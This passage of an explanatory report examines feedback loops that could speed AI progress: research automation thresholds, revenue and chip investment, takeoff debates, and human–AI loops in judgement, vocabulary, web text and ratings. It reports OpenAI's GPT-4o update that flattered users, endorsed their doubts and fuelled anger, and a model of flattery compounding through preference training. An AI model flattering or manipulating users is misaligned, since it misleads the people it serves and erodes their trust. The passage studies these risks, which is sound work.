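| 11.7-fold (the threshold) | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Even if eight times as much code meant eight times as much research effort, the loop would have had a strength of 0.56 over this period, which is too weak to sustain itself. Research would still eventually settle at about 2.3 times the pace it would have had without AI's help.

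### What the 9% and the 15% depend on

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's formula, four times as much labour makes research only 2.1 times as fast, which lowers the gain per point to about 5%.

But the recent value could also be much higher than the average. The condition depends on what the next point of capability adds, and the early points of the 16 may have added very little. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added 17%, which is over the threshold. The poll and the index are far too imprecise to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to be rising. They observe that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2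 did.

Their model also gives a possible reason why it would rise. A more capable AI researcher does the work of several weaker ones, and older estimates imply that one ECI point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The resulting gain in total research effort depends on how much of the work AI researchers do, which the model measures by their share of the research budget. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running them, one point adds only 1.5% to 3% to total effort. Even with the highest estimate, they would have to take up at least half the budget for one point to add 15%. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

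The threshold of 15% is just as uncertain as the estimate of 9%, because published figures for the growth of algorithmic efficiency differ widely. With research effort still tripling each year, they give very different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (gains at small scale only) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (gains at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
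| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest of these figures, the loop would already have passed the threshold at 9% per point. The lowest figure applies if the gains that need ever larger training runs would stop once a company stopped adding chips. In that case, better algorithms would also raise capability less than extra compute does, which would raise the threshold even further.

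METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic has doubled does not settle which row is right. If efficiency now grows twice as fast while research effort grows as before, the return is 2 and the threshold falls to about 8%. But AI agents' work counts as research effort, and if it makes effort grow twice as fast too, the return is still 1. The formula for the return is exact only when efficiency grows at a constant rate, so the calculation becomes less reliable when progress speeds up.

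The calculation also combines staff, chips and AI labour into a single quantity and assumes that each point of capability adds the same amount to it. If experiments became the bottleneck, each point would add less as models improved. But the calculation also leaves out the money that better models earn, which can strengthen the feedback by paying for more chips and data.

Companies could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing, and for spending on staff, experiments and AI agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial in which some research teams use a new model while others keep the previous one.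 The trial would have to run long enough for the experiments to finish, and measure finished research rather than lines of code or people's own estimates.

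## Feedback through investment, chips and the wider economy

The calculation that placed AI research below the threshold for a runaway left out money. Better models earn more revenue and make investors more willing to lend to AI companies or buy their shares. The companies spend this money on chips, data and staff to build better models, which earn still more. In a software-only loop, chips are an outside input. But if revenue and investment from AI fund more chips, the chips become part of the loop, and progress can run away even if it depends on buying more of them.

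### The condition with money included

Cunningham and colleagues add together three routes from one model to the next. Progress sustains itself if

research loop + training loop + experiment loop > 1

In the research loop, better models help find better algorithms. This loop's strength was about 0.28 based on the high end of METR's survey, and about 0.56 based on Anthropic's staff poll. In the training loop, revenue from better models pays for training compute and data. In the experiment loop, that revenue pays for chips to test ideas and run AI systems that do research. Because the loops' strengths add up, a runaway is possible even if no single loop has a strength above 1.

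Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the two loops that run through money, but revenue figures allow a crude guess at the strength of the training loop. Based on data in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI newsletter, 2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fourteenfold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index over roughly the same period. If better models caused all the revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 16% (ln 14 / 16). Multiplying this by 6.5, the effect of compute on capability, gives a loop strength of about 1.07.

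Better models surely didn't cause all of the growth in revenue. Some customers were just discovering what older models could already do, and You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving.

| Part of revenue growth due to better models | Training loop | Sum with research loop at 0.28 | Sum with research loop at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.63 |
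| Half | 0.54 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| A quarter | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

These sums leave out the experiment loop, which would raise them. They also assume that 1% more revenue buys 1% more training compute, which is probably too optimistic while chips are scarce. The guess is too rough to show whether the total exceeds 1, but a research loop that would slow down by itself might well run away with enough investment.

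A company can grow like this by taking a larger share of what the world already spends, but only for a while. You and Bye calculate that if revenue from the leading models kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast. Long before then, further growth would require AI to make the economy itself larger, and there is little sign of that so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

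### When a whole economy would run away

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several sectors, including AI software, computer hardware and ordinary goods. Research in one sector can make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, economic growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

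*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by the same four economists, says that growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, whether the AI makes products or does research. Checking this requires only the share of income that goes to workers, how fast ideas get harder to find in the technology sectors, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

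If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth is 13%. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Hardware research matters most because returns to research have fallen more slowly there than elsewhere. Automating a task in chip research therefore brings explosive growth much closer than automating one in a shop or factory. In one simulation, if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output goes to infinity within six years.

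The 13% depends heavily on the model's assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, so that tasks only people can do never hold everything else back. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, although AI could offset them by taking over new tasks fast enough. An economy just past the threshold could also take many decades to explode. The low figure suggests that a runaway through the economy doesn't require machines to do nearly everything, but it doesn't show that a runaway is close.

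### Revenue has outrun the supply of chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025. By late August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion a year to $105 billion. These figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. This acceleration astonishes You and Bye, because companies normally grow more slowly as they get bigger. They suggest that coding agents may have become good enough to be widely useful in late 2025, much as ChatGPT had made language models useful to the public three years earlier. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024, so this surge could fade too.

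Anthropic's revenue growth may already be slowing. Its revenue run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. From the end of July to the end of October it rose from $65 billion to $81 billion, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year. The company warns in a filing that growth could slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

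Growth in the supply of AI chips is not accelerating. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The latest quarters may look slow only because Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was between two generations of chips, and other suppliers are expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

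Between the start of 2025 and August 2026, the two companies' revenue grew about fourteenfold, while worldwide additions of computing capacity grew less than fivefold. The companies may have obtained a larger share of the new chips, and they spent some of the money on higher prices. This part of the loop is sustaining growth, but the faster inflow of money has not yet made the supply of new chips grow faster.

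Serving customers also uses chips that could be used for research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and this trade-off came up in ten interviews. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might produce research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A company that believed this would keep its best model for itself, but lose the revenue that pays for next year's chips.

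### Earnings and expectations

Anthropic has committed to more spending than its current revenue would cover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur about $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at October's level until then, it would total about $344 billion, enough to cover three-quarters of the computing bill and leave nothing for staff or other expenses. Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't need the capacity.

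By this measure, current earnings could support a large part of the spending, and the rest depends on growth that investors expect. That share has grown quickly. At the run rate of early 2026, it would have been less than a tenth. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI companies' budgets in general still depend mostly on investors' expectations. Similarly, a start-up founder told Field and colleagues in an interview that the leading companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue to get it.

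Companies now borrow much of the money. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The generative AI market brings in close to $200 billion a year, though the hyperscalers also earn a great deal from other businesses.

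The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker then reports higher sales, its shares rise, and it can invest more. This resembles the loop in which better AI leads to more chips, but it can continue for some time without any customer paying for AI. Growth in chip sales is therefore weaker evidence of a working economic loop than growth in what customers pay for AI.

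### The loop in reverse

A loop that depends on expectations can also run in reverse. If investors come to expect less revenue from AI, share prices fall, lenders charge higher interest, and AI companies order fewer chips. Their next models then improve less, which seems to confirm the investors' doubts. Circular financing makes the fall steeper, because a chip maker that has invested in its customers loses both sales and the value of its investment.

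Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026, a mild version of the first step. Morningstar reports that the shares of AI-related businesses swung wildly, led by Nvidia's. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered. The Bank of England attributes the volatility partly to uncertainty about how fast companies can build data centres and how much the investment will earn. But it saw little spillover into other markets and expected AI companies to need even more finance in 2027. There was no sign yet that the loop had reversed.

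AI investment can also slow the loop. The Bank thinks it may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make new data centres more expensive.

Even after a severe crash, the models and chips would still exist, and the surviving companies could probably buy computing power cheaply. Research on improving software could continue on the existing chips, so a crash would weaken the economic loop much more than the software loop.

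### Chips that help to design chips

AI can also improve the chips it runs on. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip arranges components on a chip, and Google has used it for several generations of its TPU chips, although other specialists dispute whether it beats the best existing methods. AlphaEvolve, the company's system for rewriting programs, later found unnecessary parts in a TPU circuit that engineers had already optimised. Both systems run on TPUs, so the feedback loop exists, but each contributes only a small part of the design.

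Once an advanced chip is designed, making a batch takes about three months if the factory already exists, and building the factory takes years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Adding power supply can take just as long. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 typically began operating about five years after requesting to join the grid.

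Companies can expand faster when they build from parts that others have already made. xAI put up the first phase of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in about four months in 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since then. Once there are no spare chips, turbines and grid connections left to buy, each further round of the feedback loop has to wait for factories to produce more equipment, whereas a better algorithm can reach the next training run within weeks.

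The slow loops may nevertheless be the stronger ones. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives these odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself:

| Loop | What AI improves | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms | about 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | about 80% |

This order rests on judgement rather than measurement, but there is a good reason for it. A software loop needs new ideas, which get harder to find. Machines that build factories and more machines can keep expanding production by copying what already works, until they run short of materials, energy or land. In their review of the economic research, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automated production would greatly raise growth by itself, whereas automated research might not. People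 still build and run the factories, so the production loop, which gets the best odds, is also the furthest from existing.

### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

A loop that needs customers, lenders, chip makers and power companies is hard to picture as one machine improving itself. Hanson argued in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that the economy as a whole improves itself. He accepted that growth could speed up enormously. By his estimates, world output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years or so among farmers, and every fifteen years in the industrial age. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But each earlier jump had spread through trade, imitation and theft, and nobody had kept it to themselves for long.

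Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in a company called UberTool. Its founders say they have found a set of tools that improve one another, and they plan to develop them in secret until they can take over one industry after another. Hanson thought a sensible investor would refuse, because innovations are mostly small, come from everywhere and depend on what other firms are making. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team deliberately used its own tools to build better ones, but it didn't take over the world, even though its tools changed it.

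Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because a mouse helps its inventor edit text but doesn't give him a better brain for inventing the next device. Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution, which turned an ape's brain into a human one with fairly few changes and produced a species that no other could trade with or catch up with. He argued that a single project that found a few such changes could pull far ahead in the same way.

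Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and surpassed the best players within days. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that one simple system could overtake centuries of shared human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, while an economy needs a vast number of skills.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described today's industry very well. General models learned many skills from one method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the companies that built them depend on thousands of staff, chips made by other companies and a large part of the bond market, as Hanson would have predicted. Two of these companies earn more than half of all generative AI revenue, which makes the industry far more concentrated than an ordinary economy, though it is still not a single small project.

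### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet took the argument further in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that most of what we call intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in the brain, because a human brain that grew up without language, books or other people would achieve little. In his view, no individual has ever designed something more intelligent than himself. Civilisation might do so gradually, over many generations, but the self-improving system would then be civilisation as a whole, which has been improving itself for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. His main example is science, which has used exponentially more people and equipment and feeds its results back into better instruments and methods, yet by his estimate progresses at a roughly constant rate.

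Yudkowsky replied within days. He agreed that surroundings matter, but argued that the brain must explain much of the difference, because a chimpanzee brought up among people doesn't become a scientist. He added that an AI could learn from the same civilisation that people do. He also argued that the history of science can't show what would happen if the researchers themselves kept getting better, because scientists have had the same kind of brain throughout.

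Because of that last point, the history of science can't prove that AI self-improvement won't run away. In Jones's equation, when people do the research, diminishing returns produce a steady pace of progress despite many more researchers. The equation behaves differently once better software supplies the researchers. Chollet's essay does establish that diminishing returns are real, and they could still prevent runaway improvement, but they aren't guaranteed to.

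### Many companies in one loop

A mathematical model from 2026 bears on whether society as a whole is the thing that improves. It uses an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. The equivalent number in the model compares how strongly one improvement helps produce the next with how fast further progress gets harder, and a runaway occurs when that number is above 1. In the model, an industry can be above 1 even when every company in it is below 1.

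Suppose there are five companies, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.6 units there in the next round. In isolation, each company's improvements would shrink every round. But companies also learn from their rivals' papers, products and former staff. If the same unit also leads to 0.15 units at each of the other four, the total is 0.6 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.2, so improvements across the industry grow every round. If half as much spread between companies, the total would be 0.9 and the improvements would shrink.

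This supports Hanson and Chollet's view that improvement happens across society, but it removes the reassurance Chollet drew from that view, because a loop spread across society can still explode. Such a loop would also be easy to miss, because a careful measurement at one company could find a loop too weak to sustain itself, as the estimates for Anthropic do, even if the industry as a whole had passed the threshold. A pause at one company might not stop the wider loop.

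The model shows only that this can happen, and nobody has measured how much the leading companies' improvements help their rivals. Copying may add little if the rivals would soon have made the same discoveries on their own. Sharing could also decline. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason was to avoid helping competitors. Secrecy would weaken the shared loop, but it would also make Yudkowsky's single project more likely.

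### How fast institutions change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that either kind of loop will determine how fast the rest of society changes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously. But they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. They also see a widening gap between AI's progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its slower progress on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

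Their argument applies most directly to the economic loop. If hospitals, banks and governments take years to reorganise around AI, customers will be slower to pay for it, and AI companies will have less to spend on chips. The argument applies much less inside AI companies, where researchers can start using a new model the day it finishes training, without having to satisfy regulators or persuade customers. AI research could therefore speed up while most of the economy hardly changed.

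Even then, the research would need chips, and the data centres that house them would need approval. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

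## Feedback through what people read, say and prefer

Besides money, the public gives AI companies text to train on and ratings of their models' answers. Earlier models can influence both. Researchers have measured how models change people and how much AI-influenced material is available to train new models, but they have nearly always measured the two separately.

### People who work with a biased AI

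The clearest evidence that models change people's judgement comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A small neural network trained on these 5,000 judgements chose "sad" 65% of the time.

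Another 50 people then worked alongside the network. They first gave their own answer, then saw the network's and could change theirs. Working alone, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it.

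People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. They switched their own answers in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those working with the network. When the researchers labeled human answers as an AI's, participants switched 32% of the time, so the label accounted for much of the AI's influence.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. They were right only 63% of the time, and a program predicting such noisy answers does well by leaning towards the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", and its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every group sad.

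A human bias of 3.1 percentage points became 15.3 in the network and then 6.3 in the next group of people, so one trip around the loop roughly doubled it. With clean answers, the network would have passed on only the original 3 points, and if people had again picked up about 40% of that, 1.2 points would have remained. Whether a bias grows or dies out may depend on how noisy people's judgements are. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the newly biased answers, so we can only guess what would happen in later rounds. They also don't know how long the bias lasts in people.

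The same kind of learning can make people more accurate. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, and they underestimated its influence.

The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants saw these pictures for a second and a half at a time. They picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards.

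### Chatbot words in human speech

Outside the laboratory, researchers can track word choice more easily than judgement. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of chatbots, such as "significant", were becoming more common in machine learning researchers' abstracts and talks. The talks are weak evidence that people's speaking habits have changed, because a speaker may be reading out text that a chatbot wrote.

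Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, avoided this problem by studying unscripted podcasts, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They had GPT models edit human texts to see which words the models favoured, and "delve" ranked first. They then estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, using a mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release. About a year to a year and a half after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the models' 36 most favoured words, 28 became more common, though only 13 of these increases were statistically clear.

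Proving that ChatGPT caused the change is hard. The words might have been coming into fashion anyway, and ChatGPT might have learned them from the same trend. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates and found no comparable rise, which makes a coincidence less likely. But ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison words, and we can't tell from podcasts whether a speaker learned "delve" from a chatbot, an article or a colleague.

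A controlled experiment by the same researchers shows that people can pick up words directly from a chatbot. The chatbot played a picture-guessing game with 496 people and consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show how long such habits persist.

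Some of the habits did not last. By early 2026, "delve" was about 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts and 35% less common in a general sample of podcasts. It had become known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

### How much of the web AI has written

Earlier AI models can influence later ones through the text they add to the web, but estimates of how much AI text is there differ widely. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that AI wrote or edited text on about 24% of web pages in August 2026. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center report, put the figure at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams ran a detector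 called Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training.

Part of the difference probably comes from how they treated the detector's mistakes. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that it flagged. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the AI pages it missed and the human pages it flagged by mistake. The basic correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of AI pages caught − false alarm rate)

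If a detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 60% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (10% − 1%) / (60% − 1%), or about 15%. The uncorrected figure of 10% is about a third too low. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text, which may explain some of the gap.

The share is higher among new pages, since many older ones were written before ChatGPT existed. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to the methodology. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used a different archive and estimated that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

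Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI's share of new English articles has stayed at about half since early 2025, according to the marketing firm Graphite. Visokay and colleagues find that growth in AI's share of the whole web has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in the two years before January 2025 to 8.1 since then. Both can be true because new pages can keep raising AI's share of the whole web even when its share of new pages is level. Neither finding is close to the forecast in a 2022 Europol report, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

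These percentages do not measure how much AI text goes into new models. Nearly four-fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues found came from sites that few other sites link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Among the sites with the most links to them, AI text appeared on only 11.6% of pages, so a developer who favours well-known sources would collect less of it. The estimates also count pages that a person wrote and AI only edited. Companies do not publish how much AI text remains after they filter their data.

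The text that does get through could make training data more uniform. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other sites were, and scored about twice as high on average for positive tone. They found no significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or its writing styles more alike. However, 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that styles were converging.

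### Training on approval

Ratings can reach a model much faster than web text. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and in early 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards it used to train an update of its GPT-4o model. It finished releasing the update on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

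OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and trusted the users' reaction. Two days after the release it changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

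OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause the problem, and that the ratings probably contributed by weakening the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The company did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the case shows how users can like a model in the short term even as it gets worse by its developer's standards.

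Flattery can also distort the ratings that are supposed to correct it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI that flattered people made them less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, yet they trusted and preferred it. If a company trained on such preferences with nothing to counter them, each model could flatter more than the last. OpenAI withdrew its update after a few days, so that episode doesn't show how far this would go.

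### A verbal habit that passed between models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and that later models used it even more. The company found that a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

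During training, the habit spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. Models write some of these examples, so a habit in one model can pass to the next. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

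This loop ran mostly inside the company and could continue without a change in public taste. Users and employees helped end it by complaining. The habit survived several releases even though the goblins were harmless and easy to count. A slight bias in political or moral advice would be much harder to spot.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to study the whole loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They suggest that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn them again, until a population settles on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

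Their mathematical model has one AI and many people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps collecting evidence, tells the AI what they believe and hears back a summary of everyone's beliefs. The mistake is that people treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. They count that opinion twice, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence. The group settles on a false answer if

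number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust value of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.05, multiplying the number of people by the two trust values gives 0.25, and the group finds the truth. With both at 0.2, the product is 4. False confidence then grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so an early error becomes permanent.

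With millions of users, almost any amount of trust would be enough for lock-in if the AI gave each person the same weight regardless of how many people there were. That assumption could easily fail. If the AI gives each person less weight as the number of people grows, so that their combined weight stays at 1, lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount individual opinions in larger groups. They also mention forces outside the model that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions.

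They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people and the authority that summarised their views. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, the simulated people's views converged near one extreme. But the same model played every part and followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the result may reflect the model's tendencies more than human behaviour.

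Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real chatbot conversations from 167,062 people. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages, and checked whether the trend changed when a new version of GPT replaced an old one. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three of the version changes they could test. Over the long term, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

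The researchers call this "early-stage evidence", and even that may overstate the case for the full loop. A new version can change how people use a chatbot for many reasons, such as longer answers or different refusals. The versions in the study also date from 2023 and early 2024, when AI text was still a small part of the web, so they had probably learned little from people influenced by earlier models. Users also form their own habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in chat logs that each person's requests and phrasing became more alike over time, which could reduce variety without any change in beliefs.

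### What happens over many rounds

Studies published in 2026 cover more rounds of the loop, mostly through theory and simulations. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a system that offers people several answers, trains on the ones they pick and repeats the process.

A simplified version shows how a mild preference can take over. Suppose that a model writes warm and blunt answers equally often, and people see two answers at a time. When the two differ, they pick the warm one 60% of the time. If s is the share of warm answers, then after the next round of training

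new share = s² + 2s(1 − s) × 0.6

The share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 60% after two, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. If half of each round's training data is human text with equal amounts of both styles, the share settles at 55%. If only a tenth is human text, it settles at 79%.

Wei and colleagues also assume that people's preferences drift towards whatever the model produces most. If the model trains only on answers people picked, an option with a large enough early lead takes over completely, and different starting points can produce different winners. If the training data includes enough fixed outside data, the system settles on the same mix of options wherever it starts. The results of small experiments with image generators and the language model GPT-2 matched the theory.

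This remedy requires outside data that the loop has not changed. Research on model collapse has used human writing for this purpose, but Yakura and colleagues argue that human writing is no longer independent now that people are adopting chatbots' words. Text from before 2022 is free of this influence but becomes less useful as the world changes.

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler model of the loop, which also ends in low diversity when people rely heavily on AI. But if people choose between competing models, several opposing camps may form instead. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Their choices differed by party, and 71% of the time they stayed with the system they had picked before. In further experiments and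 simulations, feedback from politically different audiences made initially identical models diverge.

### Why this loop need not make AI more capable

In the research loop, developers keep a change if it passes a test, for example by making training cheaper, so each round can give them a better tool for the next. When the feedback comes through the public, a change lasts if people repeat it or approve of it, but flattering more or saying "delve" more often doesn't make a model better at designing its successor.

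Ratings contain some useful information, since a thumbs down often means the answer was wrong. Training on them can make a model more helpful, but only where users can recognise a good answer. Popular models also earn more, which strengthens the investment loop. The effect on research could even be negative. Qiu and colleagues suggest that if authors and reviewers consult the same models, science may keep to the directions those models favour. People who worry about gradual disempowerment argue that changes in belief could still weaken human control over AI, even if no model becomes more capable.

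### How people and filters correct errors

Most of the simulations leave out people's ability to notice a problem and act on it. Speakers dropped "delve", and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update and filtered out the goblins. People can also restore variety when they have a reason to. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that participants given different incentives adopted less of the AI's text, and that much of the variety in their final work came from their own edits. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study of networks that repeatedly revised stories. In that study, AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI preserved it better.

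Developers can correct for double counting too. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), researchers trained models to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In simulated conversations, this reduced the drift in the models' beliefs and their later errors by 65% to 91%. It would be harder to do with a chatbot in real use, because people rarely mention where they got an opinion.

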